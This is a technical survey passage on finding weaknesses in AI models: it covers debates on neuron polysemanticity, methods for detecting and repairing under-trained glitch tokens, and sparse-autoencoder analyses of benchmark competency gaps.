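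In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence, some of which he had helped produce. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's later layers to faults in the network's architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

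Cammarata also estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In this account, many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

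A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined another Qwen model and found that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. It still describes some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic", such as one for Colorado that has a rare second role related to tornadoes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, distinguishes what activates a neuron from what the neuron adds to the model's computation. One neuron in a Llama model activates when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. Although these topics are unrelated, the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases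 they sampled. Their approach is closer to what Gandelsman and colleagues measured than older studies of what activates a neuron are, because second-order effects also concern a neuron's contribution to the output.

Other researchers are not convinced, or think the evidence is incomplete. Three months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, still described neurons as polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a method that treats neurons one at a time may miss much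 of what they do together. The inneratom-ai group plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate but has not yet published results.

All of these percentages except the one for the improved InceptionV1 come from language models, so they may not hold for the neurons in CLIP's image encoder. But Cammarata's explanation may well apply to those neurons, since the idea that neurons grow into neighbouring concepts first appeared in Goh and colleagues' 2021 study of CLIP.

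### What rarer mixing would mean for the search

CLIP mistook about 23 of 100 generated pictures of dogs for deer, whichever account of neurons is right. The contribution score requires only a word with enough weight in neurons that favour the wrong class, so the concepts need not be unrelated. Even a neuron with a single theme can cause an absurd error. The finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, which can lead CLIP to mistake a poodle covered in dollar signs for a piggy bank.

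If most neurons group related things, the main effect is that the results are less surprising, because most of the words found for "deer" will be things people already associate with deer, such as forests. A tester could then get many of them by asking a language model what usually appears in pictures of deer, without analysing any neurons. The similar-words baseline is a simple version of this approach, and only 3.3 out of 100 of its dog pictures fooled CLIP. A language model would probably suggest better words, so comparing against one would be a fairer test of how much the neurons add.

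Even a small share of mixed neurons can leave many places to search for rare failures. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 3% of them were not understood, 60,000 would need searching. Cleaner neurons would make the search easier. If a neuron has one main role and one rare one, a tester can describe both in a few words instead of 128 and draw pictures specifically for the rare role.

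Unrelated concepts may also overlap in the vectors that layers pass to one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition there but not in the neurons themselves. These vectors have far fewer entries than the network has neurons, so the directions for two unrelated concepts may have to lie at slightly less than a right angle. An object could then add a little evidence for the wrong class even if every neuron had only one meaning, and a tester who checked the neurons one by one would not find the cause.

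## Under-trained tokens in language models

A language model's vocabulary is small enough to check completely, unlike the set of all class pairs that CLIP might confuse. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens into which the model's tokenizer splits text, typically with 32,000 to 262,000 entries. Some of these tokens hardly ever occurred in training, and a model may fail even to repeat one. Researchers call them under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they cause strange behaviour.

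### How a token can miss its training

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program breaks a large sample of text into single bytes and finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often. It adds this pair to the vocabulary as a new token and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Developers usually build the vocabulary once, before they train the model.

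Each token has its own row in the model's embedding table. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. The model replaces each token in a prompt with its row and does all further calculations with these numbers, so it has no direct access to the letters. The rows start with random values, and a row can become meaningful only if its token occurs in the training text.

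A token can be under-trained when developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. For example, SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum where people count upwards together. The name, with a space in front, became a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. But OpenAI selected the training text more strictly than the text used to build the vocabulary, and probably left out most of these posts.

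BPE can also make its own tokens redundant. It had to create the token "TheNitrome" before it could create "TheNitromeFan", another username in the same vocabulary. The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name occurs, so the shorter one hardly ever appears.

### An accidental discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across these tokens while clustering GPT's token embeddings with k-means, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Tokens with related meanings tended to lie close together. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept coming up even though they had nothing to do with the clusters. Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

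When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings, it returned "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for "TheNitromeFan". One GPT-3 model replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user.

Rumbelow and Watkins counted such tokens by asking GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and a few thousand answers didn't match. They then had ChatGPT repeat the suspect tokens in lists of 50, which left 374. About 241 were fragments that the model completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". The other 133 or so caused the strange behaviour. The researchers suspected that these tokens had played very little part in training, but had no good explanation of why the tokens lay near the average.

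### From embedding weights to a test

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turned this observation into a procedure for any model whose weights are available. The procedure first uses the tokenizer to decode each token into text and encode that text again. If the result is a different token, no input can produce the original one, so it does not need testing. The procedure also sets aside control tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character.

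Next, the procedure ranks the remaining tokens by an indicator computed from the weights. One indicator uses the output table, which the model needs to predict the next token. The score of token *i* is the dot product of its row *uᵢ* and a vector that represents the text so far. An unused token is never the right answer, so training keeps lowering its score, which moves the rows of all unused tokens in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore take a set *R* of tokens that they know to be unused, average their rows and measure how far each token's row points away from this average:

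*ū* = (1/|*R*|) Σ*ᵣ* *uᵣ*

indicator(*i*) = 1 − (*uᵢ* · *ū*) / (‖*uᵢ*‖ ‖*ū*‖)

This is one minus the cosine similarity, so a low value suggests that a token is under-trained. Some models have obvious reference tokens. GPT-J, for example, has 143 dummy tokens that only round up the size of its embedding table.

If the model has a separate table for its input, the length of a token's input row, ‖*eᵢ*‖, can serve as a second indicator. Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step, and a token that never occurs gets no updates to offset this, so its row becomes short.

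Suppose each row has only two numbers, and two unused tokens have the output rows (−1.0, 0.2) and (−0.6, 1.0). Their average is (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The table uses invented values to show both indicators for three tokens.

| Token | Output row | Distance from unused tokens | Input row | Length of input row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.28 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.00 |
| zeugma | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |
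| xqReportId | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.04 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 |

For "xqReportId", the dot product with the average is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. Dividing by the two lengths, 0.5 and 1, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04. Both indicators rank this token as the most suspicious.

Finally, the tester prompts the model to repeat the suspicious tokens. Land and Bartolo count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% with every prompt. They applied the procedure to 24 models, testing the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each. Between 5% and 50% of the tested tokens met this criterion, which is 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

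For one model, OLMo, the researchers also prompted with every token to see what the indicator's ranking had missed. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 ranked most suspicious. The indicator found 92% of the failures with 2% of the prompts. Among the remaining tokens, about one in 3,000 failed.

Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some indicators need hand-picked reference tokens and that the link between a token's indicator and the model's behaviour is noisy. Their threshold is strict, so it misses some harmful tokens. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 5% will usually fail to repeat it, but the test doesn't flag that token.

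Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, object that methods based on embedding patterns may miss tokens that fail for other reasons. They look for tokens that make the model uncertain. When the model has to repeat token *t*, they compute the entropy of its prediction:

*H*(*t*) = −Σ*ᵥ* *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*)

Here *P*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to *v* as the next token. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and log 4 ≈ 1.39 if four tokens share it equally. GlitchMiner uses the gradient at one token to estimate the entropy of that token's 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy.

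Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens the method picked were glitch tokens, 10.5% more than with earlier methods. The method may still miss a token that the model confidently mistakes for another, because entropy measures only the uncertainty of the model's prediction.

### What the gpt-oss embeddings revealed

Token embeddings can also provide clues about a model's training data. In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models but described their training data only as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. The models' vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends GPT-4o's. *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cannot explain some of the polluted Chinese tokens in its own vocabulary.

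A researcher who examined the gpt-oss embedding table in September 2025 found a group of very short rows, as expected for unused tokens. But among tokens outside the basic Latin alphabet, some of the longest rows belonged to Chinese phrases from lottery and adult websites and to words in Abkhaz. GPT-5, which uses a closely related vocabulary, failed on some of these strings. When the researcher asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that means "people".

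A model doesn't see the characters inside a token, so it can hardly translate a token that never appeared in its training text. The researcher asked GPT-5 to translate 49 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. It translated 18 correctly every time and 19 incorrectly every time. The 18 were therefore probably in its training text, and the 19 were probably absent or very rare. The phrases that the models recognised also tended to have more search results on GitHub, which hosts both spam and lists of words to block, but this doesn't prove that the phrases came from GitHub.

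The result also shows that row length is an imperfect indicator. Many of the tokens that the models could not translate had unusually long rows, so a search for short rows would have missed them. Row length depends on how developers initialise and train a model as well as on how often a token occurs, so prompting is still necessary.

### Current models and a repair

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, about 1.84 million tokens in total. Each model had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. The paper classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed at least one of these tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens made up between 11.9% and 19.5% of each model's vocabulary.

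Land and Bartolo used a much narrower definition, so the difference doesn't mean that the problem has grown since 2024. A model can repeat a word correctly and still miscount its letters, and between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting task. Two versions of Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary, but 22,026 tokens failed in the smaller version and 15,878 in the larger one. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a general weakness at spelling and counting.

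Other under-trained tokens affect ordinary use. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome", a single token, as a fort-building game. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and used them in three practical tasks: answering questions about a name, copying text and completing an identifier in code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

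One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the BPE rule that creates it, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces, but this can damage other tokens. Deleting the rule for "rastructure" in Qwen3.8 also split "Infrastructure", which had worked before. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens, the share of failing tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

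GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens in a prompt with sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text, leaving the tokenizer unchanged. To choose the replacements, it tests the most promising sequences for each glitch token on the model and stores the best one in a table. This repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and left normal tokens unchanged. Building the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight GPUs, and developers have to rebuild it whenever the model's weights change. The method can't repair tokens that have no alternative spelling, which make up 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens.

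### Why developers can check every token

A laptop can compute the embedding indicator for 200,000 tokens in seconds, because with rows of 4,000 numbers the dot products require only about 800 million multiplications. Developers can then prompt the model with the most suspicious 2%, or 4,000 tokens. They can also skip the indicator and prompt with the whole vocabulary, as Tang and colleagues did. Either way, they can finish before release and repeat the check after each round of training. Tests on ordinary text are a poor substitute, because tokens too rare to be trained well are often too rare to appear in the test text.

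Checking the answers is just as easy, because the prompt contains the token the model has to repeat, so nobody has to label anything. Even so, *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) observes that developers rarely identify under-trained tokens, and recommends including tokenizers in adversarial testing.

Even a check of every token covers only the tasks and prompts it uses. A model might repeat "fortawesome" correctly and still describe it as a game. It might also handle a token in a short prompt but not in the middle of a long document. Outsiders can't compute the indicator for a closed model, but they can prompt it with suspicious tokens from an open model that shares its vocabulary, as the work on gpt-oss and GPT-5 shows.

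### Pairs of well-trained tokens

Testers can quickly try every token in a vocabulary on its own, but there are far more combinations to try. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens. At 1,000 prompts per second, a tester could try each of them in about two minutes. Trying all 16.4 billion ordered pairs would take about six months, and all three-token sequences about 67,000 years.

*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports token pairs that fail even though both tokens seem well trained. Computers store a Chinese or Hindi character as several bytes, and BPE sometimes puts a token boundary in the middle of a character. In one example, the first token contains two of the three bytes of a Hindi letter, and the second contains the missing byte followed by a Chinese character. Neither token can be read without a suitable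 neighbour, and text that mixes these two scripts is very rare.

To exclude under-trained tokens, Jang and colleagues ranked each model's vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the worse half. From the remaining tokens, they built up to 100 pairs per model that mix scripts and split a character across the two tokens. For comparison, they paired complete tokens with similar indicator values. A pair counted as a failure if the model could not repeat it with any of four prompts. They also tokenized the same kind of text as the failing pairs differently, so that no token ended in the middle of a character.

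| Model | Failures with incomplete tokens | Failures with complete tokens | Failures with the same text split differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The different split reduced the failures in four of the five models, which suggests that the incomplete tokens caused many of them. Jang and colleagues could not explain why Command-R was an exception. The percentages apply only to pairs chosen for being unlikely, but they show that a token can pass the embedding test and still fail next to certain other tokens.

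Testers could check every pair of this kind. Llama 3.1 has only about 71,000 valid pairs of incomplete tokens, and Command-R, whose vocabulary is twice as large, has about 1.48 million. At 1,000 prompts per second, the search would take about one minute for Llama 3.1 and 25 minutes for Command-R. It is feasible because Jang and colleagues worked out why such pairs might fail, which reduced billions of candidates to a short list. Developers could also prevent the problem by not allowing BPE to merge bytes across character boundaries.

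Without such an explanation, nobody knows which combinations to put on the list. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5, but the post describes a short phrase of ordinary words that prompted odd replies. Checking tokens one at a time would not find such a phrase. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ five-token sequences, too many to test them all, so developers looking for this kind of failure have to choose which sequences to try.

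## Weak concepts found with sparse autoencoders

A language model may handle every token in a question well and still answer wrongly because of what the question is about. Developers look for such failures with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, but an overall score can hide large differences between topics. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Didolkar and colleagues (2024) measured scores of 54% overall and between 27% and 74% on individual topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) breaks scores down much further, into thousands of concepts that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from a model's activations. Like slice discovery, this method looks for what a model's errors have in common, but its concepts and their text labels exist before anyone examines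 the errors.

### How an SAE is trained

While a language model processes a text, it keeps a vector for each token and updates it in every layer. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, these vectors have 4,096 entries. An SAE is a small network that developers train on a large number of such vectors, usually from a single layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, and a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation *x̂* of the original:

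*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either inactive or positive. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction in the latent space. Apart from the constant *b*₂, the approximation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*ⱼ* *fⱼ*

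The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous activations, and λ sets the balance between them. Many SAEs limit the number of active features more directly. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents SAEs for Qwen3-8B that have about 65,000 features and keep only the 50 or 100 largest activations for each token.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and it also equals 2.0 times the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, so only the penalty differs. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the pair of features and 0.20 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If the first direction represents rejecting a request and the second represents a polite tone, an SAE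 trained on many polite rejections may learn a separate feature for them.

How finely an SAE divides concepts depends on its size, sparsity penalty and training text, as well as on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.

### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, developers collect texts that strongly activate it and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. As Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a second language model can then check the label by using it to predict whether the feature will be active on texts the first model was not given.

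A label can pass this check even though the feature misses many texts that fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 examples of text that had activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and measured the feature's sensitivity by how many of these activated it. Of 1,347 features with excellent label scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitation by the language model doesn't explain these failures, since people rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Most features did well, but average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude rare features and those that depend on a long context, so the figures may overstate how sensitive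 SAE features are.

A label of this kind describes when a feature is active, not what it does in the model. To study what features do, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate from the weights which output tokens each feature makes more likely. By their criterion, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Other features may affect attention in later layers, which a summary of the texts that activate them would not reveal.

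### Coverage and scores for each concept

Competency Gaps, the method of Bohacek and colleagues, runs every benchmark question through the model and the SAE. It averages the activation of concept *c* over the tokens of question *i* to get *s*(*c*, *i*). Averaging prevents long questions from dominating, but it also dilutes a concept that appears in only one word. For example, an activation of 5.0 on one token out of 100 becomes 0.05.

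The first measure is how well benchmark *b* covers a concept:

coverage(*b*, *c*) = Σ*ᵢ* *s*(*c*, *i*) / [(1/*K*) Σ*ₖ* Σ*ᵢ* *s*(*k*, *i*)]

The numerator is the sum of the concept's activations over all questions, and the denominator is the average of this sum across all *K* concepts. A coverage of 1 is therefore average for the benchmark. If the activations of a concept for cooking times add up to 1.0 and the average sum is 4.0, the concept's coverage is 0.25.

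The second measure is the model's score on the concept, where *m*(*i*) is its score on question *i*, from 0 to 1:

score(*b*, *c*) = Σ*ᵢ* *m*(*i*) · *s*(*c*, *i*) / Σ*ᵢ* *s*(*c*, *i*)

This is an average of the question scores, weighted by how active the concept is. Suppose a benchmark has three questions, on which the concept for cooking times has activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The model gets the first question wrong and the other two right. Its plain accuracy is 67%, but its score on cooking times is

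(0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2

The low score points to the one question that is mostly about cooking times. That is only one wrong answer, so the developer would want more questions like it before drawing a conclusion.

For a suite of benchmarks, the method averages each measure across the benchmarks, weighting them equally. A benchmark in which the concept never occurs counts as zero coverage, but the method leaves it out of the average score. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept "missing" if its average coverage is practically zero, and a "model gap" if the model's average score on it is practically zero, so a score of 0.2 would not count as a gap. They set no minimum number of questions, so a concept can be labeled a gap by chance. If a model answers half of all questions correctly and a concept occurs in only three of them, there is a 12.5% chance that all three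 answers are wrong.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each already had a public SAE or a close equivalent. Running the SAE adds roughly as much computation as one extra layer, typically a few percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. The ten main benchmarks test factual accuracy (Vectara and Natural Questions), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), reasoning (AGI Eval, LogicBench, Social IQA and WinoGrande), and ethics and bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs).

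The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 45,000 concepts from an SAE trained by the company Goodfire. The benchmarks covered these concepts very unevenly. Concepts for English football and for the start of a new conversation were among the best covered, while concepts for how an assistant discusses its own instructions or keeps to professional boundaries in role play were among the worst. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 concepts, including some for regulatory compliance and for explaining the assistant's limitations. Every benchmark except Vectara missed at least 30% of all concepts on its own.

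Most of these omissions are harmless. Based on the concepts' labels, a language model classified only 4.9% of them as relevant to WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and even for Vectara, just 34.5%. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used another language model to pick out missing concepts that a benchmark should include. AGI Eval, for example, had no questions that activated a concept for assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively.

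Some gaps in coverage are easy to confirm without an SAE. In SWE-Bench, which tests models on real programming tasks, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts, and none of the 12 projects its tasks come from is a compiler or security project. In MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a concept for Cuba and one for military conflict almost never occurred together. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no question on the Cuban Missile Crisis.

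The MMLU example is less systematic than it sounds, because somebody had to recognise that this pair of features suggested an important event. The SAE equivalent it used has at least 159,000 features, which form more than 12 billion pairs, and most of these pairs presumably never occur together in MMLU either.

### Where Llama 3.1 8B scored worst

Llama did best on concepts for programming, data handling and expressing a commitment to help. Its worst concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, maintaining professional boundaries, cooking times, historical dates, palindromes and the addition sign. People had already reported several of these weaknesses in language models. Bohacek and colleagues consider another group of weak concepts, appeals to intuition, to be new.

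A low score on the refusal concept means that Llama gave wrong answers to questions that activated the concept, such as questions about stereotypes. It doesn't show that Llama refuses too rarely or too often, because the concepts are measured on the questions, before the model answers, and none of the ten benchmarks mainly tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The benchmarks also covered concepts of this kind poorly, so the scores for these concepts may rest on little data. The low score gives developers a reason to add a proper test of refusals, but the poor coverage alone would have given them the same reason.

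Bohacek and colleagues also compared their gaps with the results of AutoDetect, a system in which language models write test questions and grade the answers. AutoDetect found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories for Gemma 2 2B. After a language model matched the categories to SAE concepts, Competency Gaps flagged all 116, including the 43. For Llama, it flagged 115 of the 116. More than 10,000 of about 16,000 concepts counted as gaps for Gemma. Bohacek and colleagues interpret the additional gaps as weaknesses that AutoDetect missed, and some may be, but agreement with AutoDetect is not evidence of accuracy if the method flags nearly every category.

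### Robustness checks

Bohacek and colleagues checked the stability of their results in three ways. First, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. For Llama, the standard deviation was only 0.014 for model scores and 0.025 for coverage.

The second check removed the 100 questions most strongly associated with the 100 best concepts. The median model score fell by 0.6% on average. Doing the same for the 100 worst concepts raised it by 1.3%. This confirms that the scores depend on the right questions, but it doesn't test the labels, because removing questions that a model answers well would lower its score however the concepts were labeled.

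For the third and most informative check, the researchers analysed Llama's answers again using concepts from Gemma 2 2B and its SAE. The distributions of scores looked similar, and so did the themes among the best- and worst-scoring concepts. Among the worst, for example, Llama's SAE had a concept for explaining how long something takes, and Gemma's had one for dates and sequences of numbers. These are related, but a question about a date need not involve a duration, so Bohacek and colleagues claim agreement only on themes, not on single concepts. They chose the matching examples from long lists, so even the agreement on themes is only an impression.

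### Hard questions and invisible concepts

A concept may also score low only because it occurs in hard questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of one-step problems and 30% of three-step problems correctly, whatever their topic. If durations appear mostly in three-step problems, the concept for durations will score low even though durations don't make problems harder for the model. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave correcting for question difficulty to future work.

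A developer can get around it by changing only the concept in a question. The researchers did this once, with Qwen3-4B, which had a low score on a concept for foreign languages and names. They wrote a logic question about two people and gave it to the model ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in eight of the runs without names and three of the runs with them.

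This is the right kind of test, but it is too small to be conclusive. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the result covers only one question. The second version also differed from the first in two ways, because it added names and those names were foreign. A third version with names such as Tom and Peter would show whether foreign names are worse than familiar ones.

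Competency Gaps also can't reveal a weakness in a concept the model doesn't represent, because the SAE extracts concepts from the model's own activations. A model that cannot tell two legal terms apart may fail every question that depends on the difference, but its SAE would have at most one feature for both. The method works best for distinctions that the model makes but uses badly. An active concept doesn't show that the model is competent, since a model can represent that a question involves a derivative and still be unable to calculate it. The method measures competence only through the benchmark's scoring rule, so mistakes in the benchmark's answers can distort its scores.

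### Internal features or external embeddings

Developers could instead embed the questions with a separate model and cluster them. EvalTree, a 2025 method, does roughly this. A language model describes the skill each question requires, and the method then embeds and clusters the questions into a tree and looks for branches with low accuracy. On MATH, it found that the DeepSeek-based model was weak at problems about the roots of polynomials. Competency Gaps listed multi-digit numbers, final answers in boxes and blocks of C# code among the same model's worst concepts across benchmarks. EvalTree's description would be more useful to a mathematics teacher, but a weakness with multi-digit numbers might have a cause that affects many kinds of problem.

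Bohacek and colleagues give two reasons for preferring SAE concepts to external embeddings. External embeddings are hard to interpret because their dimensions mix many properties, and gaps found with them may not correspond to anything in the tested model. Their own robustness check raises doubts about the second reason. If Gemma's SAE yields much the same themes for Llama's answers, those themes may describe the questions more than they describe Llama. Developers whose model has no SAE could then use another model's, and an external description could reveal distinctions that the tested model fails to make. In the work on image classifiers, CLIP's embeddings often grouped errors better than the classifier's own activations did. Nobody has yet run a comparable test of SAE concepts and external embeddings on a language model with planted weaknesses.

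*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) combines the two approaches by training an SAE on vectors that join a word's embedding in context with the probabilities that the compared language models give to the word. The resulting features can therefore reflect both what a passage is about and which model predicts it better.

The strongest evidence that internal features describe benchmarks well comes from *Qwen-Scope*. The Qwen Team records the set *F* of features that a benchmark activates at the last token of each question, and measures how much of benchmark *A* is already in benchmark *B*:

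overlap(*A*, *B*) = |*F*(*A*) ∩ *F*(*B*)| / |*F*(*A*)|

About 63% of the features from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, also occur in MATH, but only 10% of the features from MATH occur in GSM8K. The team also used features alone to estimate how repetitive each of 17 benchmarks is. These estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure, based on how few questions are needed to rank 26 versions of a model in the same order as the full benchmark.

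The Qwen Team concludes from the overlap that a suite with MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. This makes sense for ranking models, but less for finding failures, because dropping GSM8K would remove the only questions in these two benchmarks that activate the other 37% of its features.

### Whether the coordinates are stable

Competency Gaps scores each feature, but another SAE might not have produced the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs as well as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

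The share of features in common was 42% for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with an SAE of 131,000 features. If the 30% figure also held for the SAE that Goodfire trained for Llama 3.1 8B, more than 31,000 of its 45,000 concepts would have no close counterpart after retraining. But the share depends on the type of SAE, and was higher for some older designs.

Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. The nearest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, so a developer who used that SAE would have had no score for those citations. Training more SAEs reduces this problem only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one were still absent from all the others.

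Training an SAE on more data makes its features more reproducible, but the usual quality measures don't show how much data is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Label scores were sometimes higher with less data, so good labels don't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

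However, Gerasimov and colleagues, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. They also found that these features lie in small regions of the latent space that reappear from one SAE to the next. Two SAEs may therefore contain much the same information in different coordinates, just as the vector (1.2, 1.6) can be represented as one feature or as the sum of two.

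This reply only partly helps Competency Gaps, because Competency Gaps scores each feature separately. If an SAE has a feature for polite rejections, they get their own score. If it instead has separate features for rejection and politeness, questions with polite rejections count toward both scores, and each score also includes other questions, such as those with a polite greeting.

### Features that respond to a few words

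Even a stable feature may not represent what its label suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that researchers had taken as signs of reasoning. These features are much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary text, but that could be because reasoning contains more words like "wait" and "therefore". Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest difference for each combination of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens (e.g. three single words or one three-word phrase) into ordinary text.

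Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, including small effects. If we count only large effects, the range is 23% to 66% in the main experiments.

For the features that did not respond, Gemini 3 Pro tried to write two kinds of counterexample: text that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way and judged that none was a genuine reasoning feature. Their standard is strict, since a feature that followed reasoning most of the time could still fail after ten rounds of searching for counterexamples. They also limit their conclusion to single features, because a model could spread its representation of reasoning over many.

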